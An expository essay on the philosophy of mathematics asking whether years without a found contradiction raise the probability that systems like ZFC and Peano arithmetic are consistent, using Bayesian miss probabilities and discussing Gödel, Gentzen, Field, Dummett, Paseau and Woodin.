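# Does finding no contradiction in a formal system make its consistency more probable?

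## The question and the logic it rests on

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a machine can check any proposed proof. It is consistent if no contradiction (a sentence together with its negation) can be derived in it. Consistency is a minimum demand on mathematics because in classical logic a contradiction proves every sentence, a rule called explosion or *ex falso quodlibet*. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so mathematicians trust their usual systems partly because people have worked in them for generations without finding a contradiction. How much that record supports consistency is a question in the philosophy of mathematics. It also matters for any reasoner, human or artificial, that adopts new axioms because they have worked well so far.

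An exchange on an internet forum posed the question concisely. The first post, dated 19 April 2015, sketched a way for an artificial agent to learn stronger axioms from experience. Its author drew on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches proofs with computer programs, and on the ordinal logics of Alan Turing's doctoral thesis, in which one repeatedly adds to a system the axiom that the system so far is consistent. The agent would observe what follows from such axioms and eventually come to believe them.

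One commenter pointed out that if the agent predicts its observations with an inconsistent formal system, then by explosion the system permits every possible observation, and the agent can predict nothing with it. Another commenter took the post to assume that the agent could avoid this by seeing that no explosion happened and deciding that an axiom was therefore safe. The first commenter asked whether that would mean having solved undecidability, the proven fact that for some kinds of question no mechanical procedure always gives the right answer. The second commenter partly conceded, and now said that the post needed a progressive method, one that gets far eventually without the agent ever knowing how far it has got. The post's author replied that seeing no explosion only raises the probability that the axiom is free of contradiction and doesn't decide the question.

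That answer sounds like common sense and may well be right, but its author gave no argument for it, and nobody in the exchange said what would count as "seeing no explosion". Filling both gaps requires some fairly elementary logic.

### How a contradiction proves everything

The derivation needs two premises and two steps. Let P be any sentence and Q any other, however unrelated.

1. P (premise).
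2. Not-P (premise).
3. P or Q (from line 1: if P holds, then at least one of P and Q holds).
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3: one of the two holds, and line 2 rules out P).

Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, traces the argument to William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris. He also points out that the argument is circular in natural deduction, the style of formal proof closest to ordinary reasoning. There, one justifies line 4 by cases. If Q holds, there is nothing left to show. If P holds, then P and not-P both hold, and deriving Q from them requires the rule being proved. Paulson still finds the informal version convincing.

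He also looks for support in particular systems, where calculation produces the explosion. Suppose someone proves 1 = 0 in arithmetic. Multiplying both sides by m gives m = 0, and multiplying by n gives n = 0, so m = n for any two numbers. A system that contains this arithmetic and predicts that a meter will read 3 also predicts that it will read 7. An odd-looking theorem isn't always a contradiction, though. Paulson notes that 5 = 0 leads to no contradiction if the other axioms are weak enough, because it then gives the arithmetic of a clock with five hours.

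Some logicians reject explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines a paraconsistent logic as one in which a contradiction does not entail every conclusion. One way to get such a logic is to reject the step to line 4. However, the commenter's problem is about classical logic, which the standard systems of mathematics use.

Explosion means that an inconsistent system has a proof of every sentence, but somebody still has to find those proofs, and they may be long. Suppose the shortest contradiction in some system takes a billion symbols. Then every sentence has a proof of a billion symbols or so (plus whatever it takes to write the sentence down), but a reasoner whose proofs run to a few thousand symbols may never meet anything strange. Absurd theorems also can't appear much earlier than the contradiction does. If the system has a short proof that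 1 ≠ 0, as any reasonable arithmetic has, then anyone who found a fairly short proof of 1 = 0 could combine the two into a fairly short contradiction. So an absurd theorem is no separate warning sign, because whoever finds one has already found a contradiction or is a few lines away from one.

### Consistency as a sentence about numbers

To reason about consistency inside mathematics one first has to turn it into a mathematical statement. Gödel's device, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in detail, was to give every formula and every finite sequence of formulas a code number by a mechanical rule. Whether the number x codes a proof of the formula with code y then becomes a question of calculation, and a machine can always answer it. Now take a system T and pick a sentence that is plainly absurd in it, usually 0 = 1. The sentence Con(T)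 is this one:

> For every number x, x is not the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1.

Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. A bounded version, Con(T, n), is true when no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. In principle, the bounded version can always be settled by writing out every string of up to n symbols and checking each one, because there are finitely many. In practice this can be infeasible, since an alphabet of 20 symbols already gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of up to 100 symbols.

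Con(T) is true if and only if Con(T, n) is true for every n. If T is inconsistent, there is a first n at which Con(T, n) fails, and it fails for every larger n too. So a reasoner who checks T's proofs in order of length will find no contradiction up to some point and then may find one, which would settle the question permanently.

Con(T) is a universal, or Π1, sentence, which means it claims that every number passes a test that a machine can carry out. If such a sentence is false, some number fails the test, and the calculation that shows this refutes the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems, this can be done even in Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system with seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication and no principle of induction. If the sentence is true, checking numbers one by one never proves it, because there are always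 more to check.

No procedure, even one cleverer than brute search, can recognise all the consistent systems. A finite list of axioms amounts to one long formula, and according to the same entry, no formal system can represent the set of consistent formulas even in the weaker of its two senses, which means that no machine can list them. A machine can list the inconsistent ones by trying out proofs from every formula in turn and reporting each contradiction it finds. If a second machine could list the consistent ones, one could decide whether any given formula was consistent by running both machines and waiting for it to appear on one of the lists. This is the basis of the commenter's question about undecidability, and it is a good objection to the claim that an agent could *decide* in general that its axioms are safe. The reply about raising a probability avoids this objection, because a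 procedure that only ever reports "more probable than before" need never give a verdict.

### Gödel's second theorem and the doubt that moves

We can learn about Con(T) either by searching for contradictions in T or by proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits the use of proof, because no consistent formal system T that contains enough elementary arithmetic can prove Con(T).

Each condition matters. T must be a formal system, so a machine must be able to tell what its axioms are. "Enough arithmetic" means, for the standard proofs, roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than the usual axioms of number theory but stronger than Robinson's. The formula that stands for "provable in T" must also behave like provability. The usual requirements are that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable; that T can itself prove this fact; and that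 T proves that whatever follows from provable sentences by *modus ponens* (from A and "if A then B", infer B) is provable. Without such requirements the theorem fails. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial formula that, if T is consistent, picks out exactly the provable sentences. When "consistent" is defined using Rosser's formula, T does prove its own "consistency". That proof gives no reason to believe that T is consistent, because the formula counts a sentence as provable only if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number, which builds in part of what was in question.

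The theorem has a short proof from the first incompleteness theorem, which supplies a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "G has no proof in T". The first theorem also shows that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. One can carry out that argument inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

An inconsistent T proves Con(T), because it proves everything. So a system's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, even if we could find one.

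A consistency proof can also come from outside the system. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axiom system for ordinary mathematics, proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers. If set theory is inconsistent, the proof is no evidence, since set theory would then prove Con(T) for any T, consistent or not. If set theory is consistent, the conclusion is true, because if it were false, some calculation would refute it, and set theory could reproduce that calculation and so prove both the sentence and its negation. The value of the proof therefore depends on the consistency of set theory. But set theory contains a copy of Peano arithmetic, so any contradiction in arithmetic would also appear in set theory, and a sceptic about arithmetic has at least as much reason to doubt set theory.

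A theory of arithmetic cannot prove the consistency of a stronger theory either, since it cannot even prove its own. The University of Birmingham's notes on the theorem describe whether it could do so for a stronger and more useful theory as the pressing question of 1931. Some consistency proofs use a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than the one in question. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic by combining otherwise weaker methods with a form of induction that Peano arithmetic does not license, and some people find that induction more evident than what it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the second theorem concerns proofs within a given system and does not exclude a conclusive argument for consistency by other means. Such arguments exist for many systems, but each depends on some principle, and a reasoner who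 wants to know whether that principle is safe faces the same kind of question again.

The remaining uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes. Someone who knows the definition of π but gives a probability of one tenth to a 7 in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place is uncertain in this way, because the definition fixes the digit but they haven't computed it. T's axioms and rules likewise fix the truth value of Con(T), and nothing about it is random. Unlike the digit, however, Con(T) can't be confirmed by a finite search.

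### Three readings of "no explosion"

Suppose an agent uses a formal system T to predict what a counter will show each day at noon. After a year, its owner reports that nothing has gone wrong. This could mean several things, which would be evidence for different claims.

Finding no contradiction could mean that someone searched T's proofs for one without success. If the search covered every proof of up to n symbols, it establishes Con(T, n) beyond doubt. Mathematicians working in their own systems have followed only a small, scattered selection of proofs, some of them very long, so their record does not establish Con(T, n) for any n of interest. In either case, any inference about the unexamined proofs depends on the miss probability, which is the probability that the search would find no contradiction if T were inconsistent.

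Or it could mean that the agent never derived two conflicting predictions. Such a conflict would be a full contradiction, so making predictions is also a way of searching for one, though a poor way. Once the agent works out that the counter will show 3, it stops. To notice a problem, it would also have to derive that the counter will not show 3, and an agent that computes each prediction by one fixed routine has no reason to try, even though both proofs might be well within its reach. A year without conflicting predictions may therefore be due more to the routine than to the consistency of T.

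The owner might instead mean that none of the predictions has turned out wrong; for example, the agent derived 3 and the counter showed 3. This compares T with the world, and it can mislead in both directions as a test of consistency. A consistent T may predict 3 when the counter shows 4, which refutes T as a description of the counter but doesn't show that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent T contains, for every noon, one theorem that matches the counter and another that doesn't, so whether the agent sees a match depends on which one it happened to derive.

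The post's author wrote of learning from the observed consequences of consistency axioms, which sounds like this last reading. For one kind of prediction, this is the same as searching for a contradiction. Suppose a machine goes through T's proofs in order and stops at the first contradiction. Con(T) implies that the machine will still be running whenever anyone checks. This is probably the most charitable way to take the proposal, but the observer then has only the record of a search that has found nothing. How strong this evidence is depends on how long such a machine could run before it stopped, and one commenter objected that some small programs run for a very long time, show no sign of ending, and then halt.

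## The case that finding no contradiction is evidence

The author of the forum post gave no argument for saying that a lack of explosions makes consistency more probable, but probability theory supplies one. Let c be the probability that a reasoner gives to the consistency of a system T before searching for a contradiction. Let m be the miss probability, the probability that the search would find nothing if T were inconsistent. If T is consistent, the search is bound to find nothing. So there are two ways to come back empty-handed: T is consistent (probability c), or T is inconsistent and the search missed the contradiction (probability (1 − c)m). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of consistency as c divided by the sum of the two:

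> c / (c + (1 − c)m)

If m is 1, the denominator is 1 and the probability stays at c. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, any smaller m makes the denominator smaller and the probability larger.

Suppose the reasoner starts undecided, with c = 0.5. If a search that would miss an existing contradiction one time in ten (m = 0.1) finds none, the probability of consistency rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. With m = 0.9, it rises only to about 0.53, and with m = 1, where the search had no chance of finding a contradiction, it stays at 0.5. So a failed search raises the probability whenever it had some chance of success, but m determines whether the increase is large enough to matter.

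With c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the reasoner had a 45% chance of finding a contradiction and having to lower the probability of consistency to zero. That probability therefore has to rise in the other 55% of cases, or else 0.5 was too high to begin with.

Finding no contradiction can make consistency more probable and still leave it improbable. If c is 0.01, because the axioms are a wild guess, then even the good search leaves the probability of consistency at about 0.09. Repeating a search adds nothing, since a second pass over the same proofs would miss whatever the first pass missed and so has m = 1. For a similar reason, when the agent predicts a counter by one fixed routine, its second year without conflicting predictions is much weaker evidence than its first, which was already weak.

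### What the calculation assumes

The philosopher Paseau, in *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel’s theorem, and inductive evidence*, gives the same calculation for any generalisation with known instances. He uses it to answer the common objection that any finite number of harmless proofs is a vanishing fraction of all proofs, so it can't support a claim about all of them. The calculation doesn't use that fraction. The relevant probability is that of the instances examined so far all being harmless if the generalisation were false.

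Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, argues that almost all the support from instances must come from some initial stretch of them. The argument assumes that every further instance adds some support and that support has a maximum, so the support from the first n instances rises towards a limit as n grows. This seems right, given the assumptions, but it doesn't settle how long the stretch is. For consistency, it could run far beyond any proofs that people will ever examine.

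In some parts of mathematics people know m, or at least an upper limit on it. Each round of Michael Rabin's 1980 test for prime numbers does a calculation with a randomly chosen number smaller than the candidate. A prime passes every round, while a number that isn't prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4. After ten independent rounds m is below one in a million, and Paseau notes that mathematicians take such probabilities at face value. Nobody has a test like this for consistency. A search through T's proofs doesn't draw at random from a pool in which a known share end in contradiction, so any value of m is a judgement, and people can differ a lot on it.

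One might also object that T is either necessarily consistent or necessarily inconsistent, so its consistency can only have probability 1 or 0. Franklin, in *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, replies that two statements can stand in more than one logical relation, and that we may know only one of them. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, someone could measure many triangles with equal sides, find equal angles each time, and infer that the next one would have equal angles too. The later proof didn't show that this was bad reasoning. Franklin's reply makes it plausible that evidence can bear on necessary truths, but a technical problem remains. The usual axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1 from the start, so it is unclear whether a reasoner who obeys them can have an m strictly between 0 and 1.

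### Why a determined search counts for more

Paseau distinguishes a half-hearted search, whose failure is little evidence that there is nothing to find, from an active search that has still found nothing after a century. Since both searches have the same outcome, the difference in the strength of the evidence must come from m.

The record of set theory includes both deliberate searches for contradictions and ordinary work on other theorems. The usual version of the theory is ZFC, which is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) together with the axiom of choice. Ernst Zermelo published the first version of the axioms in 1908, aiming to keep as much reasoning about sets as he could while blocking the paradoxes of earlier theories. People have since tried to find contradictions in the system, starting with those paradoxes. Someone looking for a contradiction tries the kinds of argument that have produced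 contradictions before. They can work backwards from an absurd conclusion as well as forwards from the axioms, and they follow up anything that looks odd. Someone trying to prove a theorem about, say, fluid flow uses familiar methods and stops once they have proved it. If they reach an absurdity on the way, they will normally assume they made a mistake and start again, so they could overlook a real contradiction.

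Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians, nevertheless concluded, in a passage that Paseau quotes, that "we have grounds for hope" that no contradiction will ever appear in set theory. Bourbaki reasoned that mathematicians can do almost all of mathematics within set theory, so a contradiction in any branch would also be one in set theory, and half a century of work in very different branches had produced none.

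This is a fair point about the parts of set theory that those branches use, but they don't use much of it. A contributor to the online thread *what accounts for your intuition that ZF and other systems for reasoning* argues that ordinary results need only numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on for a few levels. On this view, the only real evidence that ZF is consistent comes from set theorists who work with large cardinals, infinite sets so big that ZFC (if consistent) can't prove that they exist. Their work bears on ZFC because any contradiction in ZFC is also a contradiction in every system that adds axioms to it. "Only" is probably too strong, since ordinary use had some chance of finding any contradiction in the part that everybody uses. But the contributor is right that a million proofs in calculus do little to test the axioms that calculus doesn't need.

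### Who relies on the record, and for what

Hartry Field needs this kind of evidence more than most philosophers, because he doesn't believe that numbers or sets exist. Hale and Wright explain in *A Reductio Ad Surdum?* (1994) that Field thinks a good mathematical theory need not be true but must be conservative. A theory is conservative if adding it to any collection of claims that don't mention mathematical objects lets you derive no new claims that don't mention them. An inconsistent theory isn't conservative, because a contradiction implies every claim. So Field needs set theory to be consistent, but he can't use the truth of its axioms to argue that it is.

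Field (2006), in *Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency*, points out that by Gödel's theorem, any argument inside a theory T that T is consistent because all its theorems are true must fail at some step. His evidence for the consistency of ZF is the historical record. Michael Dummett quotes him, in a passage reproduced in Wiman (2003), *Truth and Consistency*, as saying that if ZF weren't consistent, "someone would have probably discovered an inconsistency in it by now". In the terms used above, Field is saying that m is small. If he is right, the rest of his argument works. Dummett replied that such an inductive argument needs non-inductive knowledge that some comparable theories are consistent.

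In the mailing-list message to which Wiman was responding, the philosopher of mathematics Charles Parsons gives a reason for accepting ZFC, which is more than believing it consistent. He says that for over a hundred years mathematicians have used the reasoning that ZFC embodies without reaching a contradiction or a conflict with results established in other ways. He adds that nobody has managed to reproduce the old paradoxes in ZFC, and concludes that "mathematical experience" has amply tested the system.

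For calculations with whole numbers, the lack of conflict between ZFC and other results is not a separate kind of evidence from finding no contradiction. If ZFC proved that some equation has no whole-number solution and somebody then found one, ZFC could also prove that the solution works, so it would be inconsistent. Paseau uses this argument to show that if ZFC is consistent, its theorems of this elementary kind are all true. Checking such theorems by calculation is therefore another way to search for contradictions.

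Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had argued even earlier that axioms should be judged by their consequences. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910), their attempt to derive mathematics from logic, they needed an axiom of reducibility that they admitted was hardly self-evident. Paseau quotes their defence that the reason for accepting any axiom is "always largely inductive": many propositions that are almost beyond doubt follow from it, nobody knows an equally plausible way for them to be true if the axiom is false, and nothing probably false follows from it. Russell had said in 1907 that this method closely resembles that of the observational sciences, with truths such as 1 + 2 = 3 as the data and the axioms as the laws that explain them.

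This is the closest parallel in the older literature to the forum post's agent, which learns its axioms by seeing what follows from them. But the three parts of the defence differ greatly in strength as evidence of consistency. An inconsistent set of axioms implies every truth of arithmetic, so deriving many truths can't by itself distinguish a consistent set from an inconsistent one. The requirement an inconsistent system violates is that nothing probably false should follow, and we can test this only by looking for probably false consequences and failing to find any.

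The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin has shown striking confidence in the record of finding no contradiction. In Vienna in 2006, he claimed that nobody would find an inconsistency within 10,000 years in ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a type of large cardinal named after him. O'Connor's *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent* reported at the time that he offered to resign his position if anybody did. According to Paseau, he also promised to demand that his chair go to whoever found the inconsistency.

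In his slides *Generalizing Gödel’s Constructible Universe*, Woodin uses a 1,000-year version of this prediction to argue that large cardinal axioms are falsifiable but not provable. Trimble, Carlson and Kocsis (2024), in *Projective Determinacy*, discuss a passage in which he calls the 10,000-year version "a specific and unambiguous prediction about the physical universe". He contrasts it with the prediction that nobody will find a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which we can make because we have a proof. We have nothing comparable for large cardinals, so the prediction has to be made without a proof, much as a prediction in physics is.

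Todd Trimble objected in that discussion that this is a prediction but not really one about the physical world. That seems wrong, or at least beside the point. A derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms would be written on paper or stored in a computer's memory, and whether one ever appears is the part of the consistency claim that we can observe. The weakness of the prediction is that it could come true even if the system were inconsistent. If the shortest contradiction were too long for anybody to write down, nobody would find one in 10,000 years. So success would support consistency only to the extent that somebody would probably have found a contradiction if there were one, which brings us back to m. Woodin's willingness to bet his job is also some evidence, because he knows the subject very well, but it mostly shows how confident he is.

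### Why the evidence can't all be proof

Paseau argues that we must rely on evidence short of proof when we ask whether mathematics as a whole is consistent. Because of Gödel's second theorem, any useful proof that set theory is consistent would have to come from some further theory, which we would then need a reason to trust. Deriving each axiom from itself in zero steps doesn't justify the axioms, since a crank's axioms can be derived in the same way. The same question arises for any other proposed foundation, and for mathematics without one.

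One response is that science can't do without mathematics, so the success of science justifies the mathematics it uses. Paseau points out that this supports the consistency of set theory only very indirectly, by way of large parts of science. It also isn't a proof. He would like to add more direct evidence, which apparently has to be non-deductive.

The argument is convincing, but it shows only what form a justification would have to take. A thorough sceptic could agree with every step and conclude that we have no such justification. Some serious mathematicians are close to this position. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow recounts a 2010 lecture in which Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said he seriously suspected that someone might one day find an inconsistency even in Peano arithmetic.

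The term "non-deductive" also covers far more than failed searches for a contradiction. Paseau uses it for any evidence short of a proof of the claim itself, including proofs of related claims. So one can accept that the case for consistency is non-deductive and still think that the failure to find a contradiction is a minor part of it.

### What supports consistency besides silence

The logician Torkel Franzén, whom MathPages quotes, doubted whether anybody accepts these theories on the basis of inductive evidence. He may well be right about many mathematicians. A set theorist asked why ZFC is consistent will probably describe the iterative conception of set. You begin with the empty set, and at each stage you form all the sets whose members you already have, continuing through infinitely many stages and beyond. On this picture the axioms are true of the sets formed this way, so they cannot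 contradict each other. Peano arithmetic has a similar but more familiar picture, the sequence of whole numbers.

Paseau thinks this is perhaps the strongest evidence of all for ZFC. In his view, we have learned from past cases that theories with clear pictures behind them tend to be consistent; we don't simply see that a clear picture guarantees consistency. One exception is Gottlob Frege's theory of collections, which he found compelling until Russell asked about the collection of all collections that don't belong to themselves, which belongs to itself if and only if it doesn't. The picture behind ZFC has survived far more scrutiny than Frege's did. Some of its authority therefore comes from the fact that no one has found a contradiction, and treating the picture and that fact as wholly independent evidence would be double counting.

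Some of the other support consists of theorems, which don't depend on anybody's failure to find a contradiction. If ZF is consistent then so is ZFC, so adding the axiom of choice can't introduce a contradiction. Without the axiom of infinity, ZFC is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Without the axiom of replacement (roughly, that if you swap each member of a set for some other object, the results also form a set), ZFC has a fairly simple model low down in the hierarchy of sets. Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic and that model can conclude that any contradiction in ZFC must use both infinity and replacement, and can limit a search to proofs that do. Paseau says that there is no genuine doubt about Peano arithmetic. That is an overstatement given Voevodsky's lecture, but few mathematicians share Voevodsky's suspicion.

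Results about Gödel's constructible universe, called L, are harder to classify. L contains only sets that can be defined explicitly from sets built earlier, and this restriction settles almost every question that set theorists want to ask. Paseau reports that set theorists are convinced that a contradiction in ZFC would appear in L, and none has. This is still an argument from silence, but L is so well understood that a contradiction would be harder to miss there, which is a reason to think that m is low.

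Set theorists also find it reassuring that different lines of research reach the same results. Woodin told Plus, an online mathematics magazine, that mathematicians can set up a hierarchy of large cardinals from many different starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes large cardinal axioms as a common scale for comparing systems from conceptually distinct domains. Paseau mentions a principle about infinite games that seems to follow from several plausible extensions of ZFC, some of which contradict one another. This convergence would be surprising if each line of research rested on a different confusion.

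It is less clear how strongly this agreement supports the consistency of ZFC itself. All those extensions contain ZFC, so a contradiction in ZFC would make them all inconsistent, and their agreement can't rule that out. Agreement helps more when two systems have separate origins and someone proves that each is consistent if the other is. Then a contradiction in either would yield one in the other, so years of searching one system without finding a contradiction are evidence that both are consistent.

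We can separate the evidence by letting c reflect the iterative conception and the partial results, and m reflect the search. Suppose that the conception and the results justify c = 0.95 for ZFC before we consider the search, and that the search has m = 0.5. Finding no contradiction then raises the probability of consistency to about 0.97. If somebody makes up an axiom system with no such conception behind it and c = 0.05, a search of the same quality that finds nothing raises its probability to just under 0.10.

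## The case that it is little or no evidence

The value m = 0.5 in the last example was made up. With m = 0.99, finding no contradiction raises the probability that the hypothetical system is consistent from 0.05 to only about 0.0505. So someone who thinks the lack of a known contradiction is very weak evidence can accept the calculation and dispute only the value of m.

### Dummett's demand for known cases

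In the passage that Wiman quotes, Dummett argues against Field that it isn't enough to observe that some theories turned out to be inconsistent fairly quickly. We would also have to know, by some means other than induction, that some theories which have gone three-quarters of a century without a contradiction really are consistent. Otherwise, he concludes, nobody has inductive knowledge that any mathematical theory is consistent.

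A doctor can't learn what a negative blood test means from the test results alone, because they don't separate the healthy patients from the sick ones that the test missed. She also needs some patients whose condition she can establish in another way. On Dummett's view, every long-lived mathematical theory has the equivalent of a negative result, since no one has found a contradiction in it, but we have no other way to establish whether it is consistent.

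However, the doctor needs patients she knows to be healthy partly because a healthy patient can test positive, whereas we know from logic alone that a consistent theory can't yield a contradiction. We do lack a fair sample of inconsistent theories. We know a theory is inconsistent only when somebody has found a contradiction in it, so the known cases may make contradictions look easier to find than they are. This sampling problem seems a better objection than Dummett's. Known consistent theories would help with it only indirectly, by reducing the number of long-lived theories that might contain an undiscovered contradiction.

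### Does Gentzen's proof supply a known case?

Peano arithmetic is the obvious candidate for a theory we know to be consistent by other means, because of Gentzen's 1936 proof. The proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is called ε₀. Waxman's *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?* sets out the argument roughly as follows.

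1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic.
2. Describe a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
4. There is no such sequence, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.

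Primitive recursive arithmetic can prove everything in Gentzen's argument except the claim in step 4 that no descending sequence goes on forever. Gentzen has to assume this claim, which is the principle of transfinite induction up to ε₀.

A smaller case shows why people believe that every descent below ε₀ ends. The first step down from ω² takes you to some ω·a + b, where a and b are ordinary whole numbers. You can lower b at most b times before a has to fall. You can then pick a new b as large as you like, but a can fall only finitely many times, so the descent ends. The same is true below ε₀, although it is much harder to see.

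Many logicians have doubted that Gentzen's proof of the consistency of arithmetic should reassure anybody. Hermann Weyl reportedly joked that Gentzen had justified induction up to ω by means of induction up to ε₀, which is far larger. Alfred Tarski reportedly said that the proof had raised his confidence in arithmetic "by an epsilon", mathematicians' usual name for a tiny quantity. Crispin Wright argued that you need to understand the whole numbers before you can understand the ordinals up to ε₀, so by the time you trust the proof you have already given up any doubt about the whole numbers.

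Waxman thinks this is too hasty. Peano arithmetic allows induction for every statement in its language, including statements with many nested layers of "for every number" and "there is a number". Gentzen's induction goes further into the ordinals, but he needs it only for statements without such layers, which a machine can check case by case. Before Gentzen's 1936 proof, someone could reasonably have thought that induction on complicated statements was the riskier of the two, and that Peano arithmetic might be inconsistent while Gentzen's assumptions were not. The proof showed that if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, those assumptions are too.

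But Waxman also denies that the proof is the "real vindication" of arithmetic Gentzen took it to be. He looks for a philosophical position that would justify Gentzen's assumptions without justifying Peano arithmetic more directly, and doesn't find one. Finitists, who refuse to treat the whole numbers as a completed infinite totality, can on the usual account justify only primitive recursive arithmetic, which is too little. Constructivists, who want an explicit construction for anything claimed to exist, already accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic with a weaker logic, and a well-known translation turns ordinary proofs in Peano arithmetic into proofs that use the weaker logic. Waxman admits that he has no conclusive argument, but suspects that Tarski was closest to the truth.

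Gentzen's proof is an awkward answer to Dummett. It doesn't rely on empirical induction, so in a sense it is what he asked for. But anyone who trusts transfinite induction up to ε₀ presumably does so because they have a clear picture of the ordinals, and they will have an even clearer picture of the whole numbers. If a clear picture can give us non-inductive knowledge of consistency, we already knew before Gentzen that arithmetic was consistent, and we might claim to know from the iterative conception of set that ZF is too. If it can't, Gentzen's proof doesn't give us non-inductive knowledge that arithmetic is consistent either.

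Dummett also asked for *comparable* theories, and Peano arithmetic is far weaker than ZF. Gentzen's methods give an even more convincing proof that pure logic, with no mathematical axioms, is consistent, but few people doubted that. The theories we can most convincingly prove consistent tend to be the least like set theory.

### The comparison with physics

Wiman replies to Dummett that we have no non-inductive check on the facts of physics either, yet people generally regard physics as inductively well supported. This is a good reply. If Dummett's principle held everywhere, nobody could infer a general law of nature from experiments without first knowing some comparable law in another way, and nobody knows any law like that. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, says that Waxman gave a decisive criticism of Dummett in his doctoral thesis but still considers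 the inductive case for consistency "fairly weak". These views are compatible, because Dummett can be wrong to dismiss the evidence even if there is little of it.

Wiman thinks the record shows only that any contradictions in ZFC are extremely non-obvious, perhaps because they are very long or very strange. He calls this a contingent fact about human psychology. Neil Tennant objected that if the shortest contradiction is extremely long, that is a mathematical fact. Both are partly right, because m depends on where the contradictions are, which is a mathematical matter, and on where people look, which depends partly on psychology.

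Wiman also suggested that Karl Popper's view of science makes it reasonable to conjecture that ZF is consistent, because nobody has refuted it. Tennant doubted that Popper meant his view to cover such claims. Even if Popper did, his view would not support the forum post's argument, because he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable.

### Failed searches for a proof

Another objection comes from a 2013 exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Timothy Chow remarked that physicists already had enough evidence that ZFC is consistent. Weaver (2013), in *extramathematical notions and the CH*, doubted that the success of physics could be such evidence, because much weaker systems are enough for all the physics that experiments can test. Chow (2013) answered that he had meant only that people have looked for a contradiction and haven't found one. Koskensilta (2013)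 then asked why, if that is all the evidence, we shouldn't conclude with equal conviction that ZFC can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, since people have looked for a proof and haven't found one.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved or refuted it when Koskensilta wrote, and few mathematicians thought this showed that no proof existed.

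The phrase "with equal conviction" is too strong. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the Riemann hypothesis. So the claim that ZFC doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis implies that ZFC is consistent and goes further. It can't be more probable than the claim that ZFC is consistent, and it may be much less probable.

The prior probabilities also differ. Most mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and ZFC can reproduce most of the proofs that have settled natural conjectures about whole numbers, so there is reason to expect that a proof exists. With consistency, the iterative conception and the partial results give reason to expect that no contradiction exists.

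People can miss a proof for a very long time. The weak Goldbach conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved this for all sufficiently large odd numbers in the 1930s, and Harald Helfgott proved the rest in 2013. Anyone who concluded in 1900, after more than 150 years of failure, that no proof existed would have been wrong. For hard theorems, m is often close to 1. We have no comparable experience of someone finding a contradiction in a system as heavily used as ZFC, which could mean either that m is low for contradictions or that there was none to find.

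The comparison of effort favours Koskensilta. A great many mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Andreas Blass writes in the thread *which failed attempts have there been* (2019) that competent set theorists who doubt the consistency of ZFC are rare, and that those who have seriously looked for a contradiction are even rarer. The only one he could think of was Jack Silver, who didn't publish his failed attempts but did publish a lot of good set theory that came out of them. So when Chow says that people have looked, he is relying mostly on people who were doing other work, which should raise our estimate of m.

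Suppose we give a probability of 0.05 to there being no ZFC proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and set m = 0.95 for the search so far. The failure to find a proof then raises 0.05 to about 0.0525, while in the earlier example the probability that ZFC is consistent rose from 0.95 to 0.97. Nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from the starting probabilities. This is roughly Koskensilta's point, since he asked only what would follow *if* the failed search were all the evidence we had. His objection works against anyone who bases confidence in ZFC on the search alone, but it doesn't show that the search is no evidence.

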